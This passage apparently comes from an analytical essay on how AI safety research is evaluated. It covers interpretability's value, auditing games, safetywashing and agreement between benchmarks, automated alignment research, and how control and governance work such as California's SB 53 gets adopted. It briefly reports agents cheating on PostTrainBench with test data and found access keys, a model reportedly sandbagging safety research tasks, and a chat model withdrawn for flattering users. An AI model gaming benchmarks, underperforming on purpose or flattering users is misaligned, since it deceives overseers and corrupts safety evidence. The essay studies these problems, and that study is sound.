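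### Whether the subfield was worth its people

In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris went further than either announcement, concluding that mechanistic interpretability had probably done more harm than good by taking people away from other work. Shlegeris also thought the subfield's air of ambition had made its research worse, and would have preferred people to adopt the pragmatic attitude earlier or describe their progress towards ambitious goals much more carefully. Dan Braun still valued some of the ambitious work but would not call it ambitious to apply SAEs to a new problem or improve them slightly, so Braun and Shlegeris may agree about many of the papers.

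Judging what AI safety gave up when researchers chose interpretability requires guessing what they would have done instead. Suppose 100 people each spent a year on interpretability and produced one unit of value, and that a year of AI control research would have produced three. Suppose also that anyone who would not have worked on control would have left AI safety.

| Share who would have worked on control | Value of the alternative | Net effect of interpretability |
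|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | −200 |
| 50% | 150 | −50 |
| 33⅓% | 100 | 0 |
| 20% | 60 | +40 |

Someone who thinks control research is three times as valuable as interpretability should still be glad that interpretability existed if fewer than a third of its researchers would otherwise have worked on control. Nanda and colleagues suspect that interpretability has been especially attractive to safety researchers who like empirical science. Some of these people might have had little interest in other safety work, while others chose interpretability because they thought it was the best way to reduce the risk from AI. Interviews could give a rough idea of the proportions, but they would have the same weakness as the surveys of fellowship alumni, because people are not very good at judging what they would otherwise have done.

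The value of a year's interpretability research is easier to study. Auditing games could compare teams that use a model's internals with equally skilled teams that do not. Both would have the same time, computing power and training data, and would look for flaws that no document describes. Repeating the games on each new generation of models would show whether internal tools gain an advantage as written reasoning becomes less informative. If they never do, that would support Shlegeris's verdict.

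To track benefits that arrive late, companies could publish, for each serious problem found before a release, which tools found it, whether a simpler tool had missed it, and which earlier research those tools depended on. Nanda and colleagues believe that the attempt to reverse-engineer whole networks did produce some useful tools. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, however, subtracting a single pattern worked better than the SAEs on which the subfield had spent so much effort.

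## Safety benchmarks and research that can be scored automatically

An auditing game produces a number, such as how many teams found the hidden flaw. Benchmarks can provide one for a whole line of research. An unknown student can then show that a new method beats a famous laboratory's, and a donor who doesn't understand the method can still compare the scores. They don't have to rely on anyone's judgment of which research is good, though they do have to trust whoever designed the benchmark.

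### A number for alignment auditing

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) describes "numbers-go-up" fields, in which researchers agree on a measure and work to improve their results on it. Researchers who design network architectures, for example, try to reduce a model's error in predicting text. Alignment researchers have no such measure. Marks, who led Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, thinks this leaves newcomers unsure what to work on and gives a few prominent people too much influence. It also means that researchers often learn whether a project went well only from how others receive the finished paper.

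Marks proposed measuring tools for alignment auditing, the search for hidden bad behaviour in a model, by how much they raise an AI agent's success rate. The agent investigates the same deliberately flawed model many times, with and without the tool. If it succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts without the tool and 55 of 100 with it, the tool adds 15 percentage points. Human investigators could not repeat the test, because they would know the answer after the first attempt.

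When Marks wrote, only one good test model existed for open-ended audits, and it had taken 8 to 12 person-months to build. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues have since released 56 in *AuditBench* (2026). Researchers implanted the flaws in all of them, and Marks had warned that tools developed on implanted flaws might miss flaws that arise by accident. One remedy Marks suggested was to test the agents on released models with known problems, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users.

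Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, strongly disagreed with the proposal, arguing that great science introduces ideas that existing measures cannot assess. Predicting which problems in biology Darwin's theory would solve, for instance, would have been about as hard as coming up with the theory. Ngo considers a bad measure worse than none, and wants junior researchers to understand misalignment for themselves instead of optimising somebody else's proxy.

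Marks agreed with Ngo about bad measures but defended auditing games, arguing that a good way to prove an insight is to solve a problem nobody else can. Ngo's argument is strong against making a whole field pursue one score, but weaker against using that score to check whether a finished tool works. Ngo also did not identify a specific fault in auditing games.

Fabien Roger thought most of the value lay in building good test models, because a given method tends to find a given flaw either almost always or almost never. If so, raising an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent matters much less than finding a flaw that every other method misses. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research liked the proposal but worried that the test models would differ too much from the most dangerous ones. Current models are bad at concealing their aims, so simply questioning them works well, but Greenblatt does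 not expect that to last.

### Safetywashing

A safety benchmark may also measure general capability rather than safety, so that scores rise simply because models become more capable. If so, a company can train a bigger model, publish its higher safety scores and present ordinary product development as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), by a team led by the Center for AI Safety, named this practice and introduced a test for identifying benchmarks that make it possible.

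They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They converted each score to a standard score, *z*, which is the number of standard deviations by which a model was above or below the average on that test. Then they combined the 12 into one number:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The weights, *w*, come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results on which the models differ most. The resulting score captured 71 per cent of the variation in the results, so models that did well on one test usually did well on the others. A small Qwen model scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

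Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings matched. With *n* models and no ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n³ − n)

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. The correlation ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. In the study's results, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

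| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on scalable oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
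| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The ability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, and Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.4 as low. By this standard, TruthfulQA largely measured ability. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked ability.

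The scoring rule could matter as much as the subject being measured. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. On the same set of questions, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a more accurate model can look better calibrated when it is not.

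Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to skip problems that bigger models will solve anyway and work on those that will persist or get worse. This is sensible advice for choosing topics, but a correlation with capability across models does not show what a particular method achieved. A researcher who makes one model more truthful without making it more capable has still improved it, even if TruthfulQA is a poor way to compare different models. Ren and colleagues reply that people stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular. They point to BBQ, a social bias test that includes some ordinary comprehension questions for comparison. Google DeepMind reported results on those questions as a safety measure, although scores on them had a 0.77 correlation with capability.

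A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since a benchmark that gave random scores would also have one. And as the WMDP result shows, more capable models aren't necessarily safer overall even when the correlation is high. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, similarly notes that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon.

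### Whether safety benchmarks agree with each other

Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, though they dropped eight of the benchmarks from the main analysis because of technical problems. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to each other. This supports the 2024 result with newer models and more benchmarks.

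The bias benchmark BBQ is a poor measure of bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

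The grading method also made a large difference. Among the benchmarks for refusal, reasoning and comprehension, those that used a language model as the judge tended to agree with each other, and using this method predicted agreement better than whether two benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing. A concept such as bias may have several parts that do not vary together, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

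In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied eight benchmarks with up to 192 models. Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability while allowing for the difficulty of each question. A single safety factor explained 47 per cent of the differences between models. Three factors explained 77 per cent, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with correlations of about 0.7, so training a model to refuse more can raise one safety score and lower another.

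The third factor rests on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which are the only two of the eight that grade answers by searching for set phrases. Given what Desai and colleagues found about grading methods, the similarity between these benchmarks, and therefore the factor, may be partly an effect of how they are graded.

Agents, which act instead of just answering, are even harder to rank. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared 18 models on three agent benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, where models judge records of other agents' actions, Llama came last at recognising harmless records, getting only 4 per cent right. AgentHarm deducts points for each part of a harmful task that the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails scores as well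 as one that refuses. Llama may therefore have scored well partly because it was unable to complete the tasks.

Wang and colleagues also nearly reported a trade-off that disappeared when they included more models. The correlation between AgentHarm scores and the ability to recognise harmless records was −0.64 in their first seven models, but 0.02 with 18. A quarter of random sets of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The 2024 study used 26 chat models, which is a better basis than seven, but its individual correlations probably have wide margins of error too.

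### The same name for different calculations

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018, including 57 from 2023, and records how each calculates its scores. Many use the same name for scores they calculate differently.

| Name of the score | One benchmark's meaning | Another's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score | The model withheld forbidden information (NESSiE) | A weighted rating of medical safety (MedSafetyBench) |
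| Refusal rate | Refusals of harmful requests (SafetyPrompts) | Refusals of harmless requests (OR-Bench) |
| Accuracy | Correct short factual answers (SimpleQA) | Obedience to explicit rules (RuLES) |

A refusal rate of 90 per cent would be good on SafetyPrompts but terrible on OR-Bench, although OR-Bench's label, "over-refusal rate", makes the difference clear. "Safety score" is more misleading because readers can't tell the difference from the name. Solanke gives many such examples but does not count how many of the 195 benchmarks have this problem.

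Maintenance is also poor. Solanke classes the code repositories of 137 benchmarks as stale, along with 96 datasets on Hugging Face, but does not say how long a repository must go unchanged to count as stale. Some benchmarks may be finished and need no changes, but old questions can leak into training data, and nobody will replace them if the benchmark is not maintained. Also, 165 of the benchmarks are only in English.

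About 36 per cent of the benchmarks have appeared only as preprints, which Solanke considers risky because other people build on them before anyone has reviewed the method. The main example is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The 2023 preprint that introduced it has more than 2,600 citations but has never been peer reviewed. Many of those citations are probably for a well-known method of attacking language models that the preprint also introduced. The citation count therefore shows how widely researchers use unreviewed work, but not how many rely on AdvBench to measure safety.

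### Goodhart's law

Even a well-designed benchmark can stop being a good measure of safety once people try to do well on it. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Safer models may well get higher scores before anyone optimises for a test, but developers then look for the easiest way to raise the score, which may have nothing to do with safety.

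R-Judge has an especially cheap way. Its main score is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, so its recall is 1, and its precision is 0.527. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this was higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models they tested, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini scored only 0.70, although it correctly cleared 97 per cent of the harmless records.

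A developer that trained a model to maximise F1 could end up with a monitor that raises the alarm at everything, though nothing suggests that any developer has exploited this. Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records. A monitor that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 on this measure, the same as guessing. NESSiE prevents a similar trick by pairing its questions. To pass, a model must withhold information from someone who should not have it and provide information to someone who should, so a model that always refuses or always complies will fail. Many benchmarks lack such a check. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 24 of 40 agent benchmarks measure only safety.

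AI agents have already cheated on a benchmark. PostTrainBench tests how well they can improve a small language model with limited computing power. Some agents trained the model on the test questions, downloaded one that somebody else had already improved, or used access keys they had found. The benchmark therefore needed built-in checks for cheating.

Marks points out that researchers trying to improve text prediction rarely game their measure, although they could. One reason may be that capability researchers find out fairly soon when a higher score does not lead to a better product, whereas safety work can easily fail without anyone noticing.

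### When AI systems do the research

Scores have become more important now that AI agents carry out research themselves. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes kinds of research by how people can evaluate the results. In *number-go-up* tasks, a score shows how good the result is. In other empirical research, people have to interpret the experiments, and in conceptual research, they mostly have to judge the arguments. Carlsmith accepts that many number-go-up tasks also require conceptual thinking.

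Agents do especially well when they can see their score. *Takes on automating alignment* describes an Anthropic experiment in which models ran repeated experiments on an alignment task and outperformed human researchers. According to the essay, people might have done better than the models if they had run as many experiments, but the ability to run more is one of the main advantages of agents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how much research the company's agents can do alone. Of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of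 those that involved writing code to run finished models.

The figures cover OpenAI's research in general, not just safety research. They also depend on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. The rise overstates the agents' improvement if researchers learned to pick suitable tasks, and understates it if they became more confident and handed over harder ones.

Doubling the completion rate does not necessarily double productivity either, because somebody has to check the results. Suppose researchers give agents 100 three-hour tasks, check every result and redo the failures themselves. Without agents, the work would take them 300 hours.

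| Time to check each result | Researchers' hours at 23% success | Researchers' hours at 46% success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 281 | 212 |
| 2 hours | 431 | 362 |

With quick checks, the time saved rises from 19 hours to 88. With slow checks, the researchers would do better without agents in both months. At a 46 per cent success rate, agents save time only if a check takes less than about an hour and 23 minutes. Automatically scored tasks take almost no time to check, which is a strong reason to give them to agents.

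*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, proposes that the field build one large benchmark of safety research tasks, such as auditing games and tests of resistance to jailbreaks. The benchmark, which would be called AISafetyResearchBench, does not exist yet. It would show researchers which tasks they can delegate to which models, and frmsaul hopes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would compete for first place. Companies already use benchmarks for AI research that makes models more capable, and frmsaul wants safety research to speed up just as quickly.

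The benchmark might also reveal models that deliberately underperform. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested detecting similar behaviour by looking for models that fail easy questions but pass hard ones. When they instructed models to behave differently on only some of the questions, the method caught at least 80 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of normal models. It is less useful against a model that underperforms equally on every question, unless investigators have the model's earlier results.

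Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent intends to mislead anyone. Alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, such as deciding whether a set of experiments is enough to justify releasing a model. Good results on the scored tasks can make the whole assessment look strong even when some of these judgements are weak.

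### What researchers might neglect

If agents make scored research much cheaper, there will be more of it. The effect on researchers is less clear. frmsaul expects automation to free them for the work that remains, such as building threat models, choosing what to measure and interpreting surprising results. That is plausible for an established researcher with secure funding, but a newcomer who needs a publication within six months has more reason to choose a task with a leaderboard. A company can also buy another thousand agent runs more easily than it can hire somebody with good judgement. frmsaul knows of at least two small companies that specialise in selling safety research tasks for AI models, and there is no similar market in threat models.

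Some of the neglected work would be technical. frmsaul admits that it is hard to score whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models, which may be the most important thing to know about it. The 2024 study of safetywashing left out anomaly detection and trojans (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) because they had no well-established benchmarks. A funder who relied on benchmark scores would have had no evidence of progress in either area. Much governance research would also go unscored, because no automatic test can establish whether a proposed law is good.

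Records of how researchers spend their time should show whether effort is shifting toward easily scored problems. OpenAI already tracks how its researchers divide their time. Other laboratories could do the same and publish how many hours people spend on problems without a score. A laboratory that counted only completed tasks would look more productive each time it moved someone from a hard problem to an easily scored one.

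## AI control and governance: judging research by who adopts it

People who judge research on AI control and AI governance look at which companies apply a safeguard and which officials act on a recommendation. They look at adoption because a safeguard that scores well in a laboratory protects nobody until a developer uses it, and no leaderboard can rank two proposals for a law. Paper counts help little because the conference tracker lists only 9 papers on control and 26 on policy and governance.

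Control studies generally estimate a safeguard's effectiveness by measuring how much useful work a model still does under it, and how much harm gets through when testers treat the model as hostile. Developers decide whether to adopt the safeguard, and they have to weigh its benefits against its financial cost, the delays it causes and its false alarms.

Counting the companies that use a safeguard is a crude way to measure adoption, because it ignores how much of each company's work the safeguard covers. Suppose four companies' AI agents do equal amounts of work and take equal numbers of harmful actions, and a safeguard stops half of the harmful actions it covers. If three of the companies apply it to a tenth of their agents' work, it stops about 4 per cent of all the harmful actions. If only one company uses it but applies it to everything, it stops 12.5 per cent. A count of adopters would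 rank the first case higher, although the safeguard stops about three times as many harmful actions in the second.

The users of governance research are legislators, regulators and company policy staff. They rarely list everything they have read, and a bill may change many times before it becomes law.

### Low risk without much help from safeguards

Anthropic seems to be a heavy user of control methods. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk that its models have bad aims and act on them when the stakes are high. The report describes sealed environments, code reviews and monitoring of the models' activity inside the company. It argues that the risk is low by combining claims about capability (the models probably can't do much in secret), alignment (they probably have no severe hidden aims) and mitigation (the safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the scenarios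 considered).

METR, which helped investigate OpenAI's runaway agents, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

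So a company can adopt control research, avoid a catastrophe, and owe that good outcome mostly to something else. A simple formula with invented numbers shows how:

risk = chance the model could cause a catastrophe × chance it would try × chance the safeguards fail

Let the chance that it would try be 10 per cent, and let the safeguards work half the time.

| | Chance the model could cause a catastrophe | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards |
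|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| Strong model | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |

With the weak model, the safeguards lower the risk by 0.005 percentage points, and an observer would almost certainly see no catastrophe with or without them. With the strong model, equally good safeguards lower it by 2.5 points, 500 times as much. Most of the value of today's control research may therefore lie in the future, if the safeguards still work on stronger models, which is doubtful. A funder who looked only at the present risk would give the research too much credit if they assumed that the safeguards explained the good outcome, and too little if they concluded that the safeguards were useless.

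Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their verdict on the safeguards is an expert reading of a document and not the result of a test. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but it did neither. After Anthropic's feedback, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but did not change its conclusions.

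METR had come to a similar view of an earlier report. In February Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests, which indicated that the model was not capable of such research in key fields.

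These reviews are also a kind of safety research, and their influence is unusually easy to trace, far easier than influence on a law. METR pointed to specific faults and wrote an updated review in anticipation of specific changes to the report, and anyone can compare the versions.

### Process tracing

Political scientists often need to explain an event that happened only once, such as a war or a new law, and they have no control group either. One of their methods is *process tracing*, in which they break a causal story into links and test each one against rival explanations.

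Some tests can only rule out the claim that a report influenced a bill. If the report led to a clause, somebody must have seen the report or a draft of it before writing the clause. Failing this test disproves the claim, but passing it proves little, because many other things also happened before the clause was written. Other tests can only confirm the claim. An email showing a legislator's aide pasting a paragraph from the report into the bill would be strong evidence, but the lack of such an email means little, since most influence leaves no such trace.

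The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one story than under the other:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the research mattered ÷ chance of the evidence if it did not)

Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that a report shaped a bill, then finds a press release in which the bill's sponsor credits the report. Sponsors like to cite experts, so the investigator might expect this 95 per cent of the time if the report shaped the bill and 60 per cent of the time if it did not. The press release therefore raises the chance that the report shaped the bill only from 50 to 61 per cent. Stronger evidence would be a provision in the bill that had appeared only in the report. The investigator might expect to find one 40 per cent of the time if the report shaped the bill and 4 per cent of the time if it did not, which would raise the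 chance from 50 to 91 per cent.

Long stories are also less likely to be true than they seem. If a story has four links, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the whole story has only a 41 per cent chance of being true.

### From a Californian report to a Californian law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a good example for this method because its sponsor named the research behind it. The law passed in September 2025 and applies to frontier AI, the most capable models.

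In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, and convened a group of experts to advise on what to do instead. In June 2025 they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which outlined a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies could check their claims.

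About three weeks later, on 9 July, Wiener's office announced amendments to turn SB 53, until then a narrower bill, into a transparency law for the largest AI companies. In the press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his office attributed the new provisions to the working group's recommendations and repeated the phrase "trust, but verify". This is good evidence that Wiener's staff had read the report, but weaker evidence that the report changed what they wrote. The governor had vetoed Wiener's last bill, so Wiener had an obvious reason to cite the governor's own experts.

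The timing also limits what can be credited to the report. Wiener had put the law's whistleblower protections into SB 53 before the working group published its first draft.

The bill's basic approach survived the legislature. But lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and gave up safety and liability provisions, Winshell (2025) reported for the San Francisco Public Press in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. In a follow-up article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell found that late amendments also reduced the number of people who qualify for whistleblower protection.

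Several other things could explain what did pass. SB 1047 would already have made developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report incidents, so Wiener did not need the working group for those ideas. New York's legislature was working on its own law at the same time, which suggests that the idea was no longer confined to California. Dario Amodei, in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), says that Anthropic "played a key role in SB53" when supporting it was politically risky, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He was defending the company against criticism and had a reason to emphasise its role, but a large developer's support could well have made the law easier to pass.

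The most plausible reading is that the report contributed political cover more than new ideas. It gave Newsom a way to sign a law on a subject where he had recently vetoed a bill, and it gave Wiener a version that Newsom's own advisers had in effect approved. Even so, if there would have been no law for several years without the report, rather than a modest one in 2025, it mattered more than many original papers. An investigator could test this reading by asking Newsom's staff what they would have advised if the same bill had arrived without the report, and comparing their answers with memos from the time. The drafts of the bill would show which clauses changed after the report came out.

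GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is putting the law into practice, also traces the law's approach to the working group. It first appeared at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Ziosi wrote it with twelve co-authors, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led the working group. Somebody without a stake in the working group's report should judge how much it mattered, though Cuéllar's role is no reason to doubt the dates or the wording.

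### From influence to risk reduction

Even a perfect trace would end with a law, and a donor also wants to know how much safer the law made anyone. In 2022, while writing up the experiment on Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants, Nuño Sempere made a rough attempt to get all the way to risk for one research group. This was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford and had received one of the grants. Sempere made four guesses:

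- There is a 12 per cent chance that somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, before 2030.
- If so, there is a 30 per cent chance that it will happen in Britain.
- If so, there is a 90 per cent chance that DeepMind will build it.
- GovAI's work raises the chance that this will go well from 50 to 55 per cent.

The last guess is a rise of 5 percentage points, so the calculation should be:

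0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 0.162%

Sempere published 0.081 per cent, exactly half as much. The most likely explanation is that Sempere also multiplied by the starting chance of 50 per cent. The published figure would be correct if GovAI raised the chance of a good outcome by a twentieth of its starting value, from 50 to 52.5 per cent.

This error matters much less than the uncertainty in the last guess. Sempere thought a better estimate could be anywhere from under 0.5 to over 5 points, and used a range of 0.1 to 10 points in a second version. To convert the results to money, Sempere borrowed an estimate that donors should be willing to pay at least $100 million for each 0.01 percentage point of risk reduction.

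| Guessed rise in the chance of a good outcome | Reduction in risk | Value at $100 million per 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.003% | $32 million |
| 0.5 points | 0.016% | $162 million |
| 2.5 points | 0.081% | $810 million |
| 5 points | 0.162% | $1.6 billion |
| 10 points | 0.324% | $3.2 billion |

The first three guesses are the same in every row, but the answer still varies a hundredfold. When Sempere replaced all the guesses with ranges, the average was 0.52 per cent, more than six times the original figure.

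The five points came mostly from one observation, that Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. Sempere read this as a sign that people who could put safety strategies into practice were in the right place. The appointment is a reasonable sign of adoption, but it doesn't show which decisions Dafoe would change or whether the changes would help. One reader thought the result was too optimistic and missed GovAI's main benefit, bringing new people into the field. Sempere replied that a crude figure was still meaningful, and valued the method because critics could see and challenge each step.

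GovAI gets credit in this calculation only if DeepMind builds AGI in Britain before 2030, so any influence on Californian law or on a company in San Francisco counts for nothing. Raising the 12 per cent figure to 24 would also double GovAI's estimated impact without any change in its work.

The 2018 grant was for $429,770, and even the lowest row of the table is worth about 75 times that. A donor who accepts the price of risk reduction, and is confident that the group does more good than harm, doesn't need a precise estimate to approve such a grant. But a donor choosing between GovAI and another governance group would need to know which row each belongs in, and there isn't enough evidence to determine that.

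### Signs of success for advocates

Before research can become law, someone also has to draft a bill and persuade legislators to vote for it. Jason Green-Lowe, the former head of a Washington advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had three AI governance researchers for every advocate. He said many good ideas were "orphaned" because nobody was available to do this work. On this view, the low adoption of governance research may reflect a shortage of advocates more than the quality of the research.

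Donors fund the advocates without agreeing on what success would look like. If Green-Lowe's donors had said in 2023 what they expected for their money, such as how many bills a group should be able to edit for $2 million, Green-Lowe might have turned the money down as too little for the job, or redirected the group's work towards what they wanted.

Green-Lowe proposed several things to count:

- meetings with politicians, and events that a significant number of them attend
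- favourable mentions in the mainstream press
- endorsements that appear in the press releases of congressional offices
- edits to bills, weighted by importance
- edits to regulations and executive orders, and citations of the group's legal briefs in court opinions.

Meetings, endorsements and edits to a bill are not equally good measures of influence. An advocate can hold 20 more meetings without changing anybody's mind, and an endorsement may only show that two parties already agreed. An edit to a bill is much closer to the outcome, and an evaluator can check it by comparing the text before and after. But a group that knows its donors count edits has a reason to collect small ones that nobody opposes and to avoid a hard fight over a clause that matters. Somebody who understands the bill would have to decide how much weight each edit gets.

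Combining the counts with process tracing would probably work better than using either alone. Donors could use the counts to check that a group is active, agree on a few outcomes in advance, and pay for process tracing when a group claims a major success. Each trace requires interviews and documents, so tracing every meeting would be impractical. A few failed campaigns are worth tracing too, because someone who studied only laws that passed would miss SB 1047, which failed but led to the working group and the law that followed.

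Green-Lowe accepts that all this takes more deliberate effort than evaluating a malaria programme, whose staff can see whether fewer people fall ill, and that researchers have developed fewer experimental methods for politics than for public health.

### Influence that nobody can publish

Some of the most important influence happens in private. An official may accept advice on condition that the adviser keeps quiet about it, and a company may change a safeguard without explaining why. Evaluators who rely on public records will undervalue people who work this way. But if they take private claims at face value, they will overvalue good storytellers. Such claims are also hard to add up, because five groups may each sincerely believe that their own meeting was decisive.

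Control research has the same difficulty. Strauss and colleagues found that the leading AI companies have far more citations for safety research than the universities do. They also point out that only the companies have the logs and incident reports from their deployed systems. Outsiders can find out that a company has adopted a safeguard and still have no data on what happened afterwards.

A trusted outsider can see some of this evidence in confidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent attempt to assess how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and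 whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Readers of such an assessment know where evidence was redacted, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. This is a serious limitation here, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Funders could set up something similar for political influence. An evaluator would read emails and early drafts in confidence, interview the officials, and publish a verdict and the type of evidence behind it, such as "two officials independently named this memo" or "only the group itself makes this claim". That would be far better than an unsupported success story. However, the officials would have to agree, and those who had taken the most sensitive advice would be the least likely to.

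### Adopted and still wrong

If an influential recommendation is mistaken, every new adopter adds to the harm. A law based on it might require companies to focus on the wrong risk, or reassure the public about models that nobody has examined properly.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares California's law with newer ones in New York and Illinois. All three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If success is measured by counting adoptions, research that recommended these measures now looks three times as successful as when only California had acted. But if legislators in New York and Illinois copied a law that had barely taken effect, their decisions add almost no evidence that it works.

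Adoption can also mean less than it appears to. A checklist of SB 53's features would show whistleblower protection as present, despite the late amendments. To judge whether the protection worked, an evaluator would have to find out who can use it, whether anyone has, and what happened to those who did.

SB 53 offers a fairer test than most laws because one of its purposes is to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. Evaluators can look for cases where a disclosure changed a decision, or where an official checked a company's claim and found problems with it. METR's review of the February report was voluntary and did not result from the law, but it gives an idea of what such a check can find. If officials in the three states never challenge a disclosure, either the companies' claims were sound or nobody examined them closely, and counting the states with such a law would not show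 which.

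## Quality-adjusted research years and the case for one common unit

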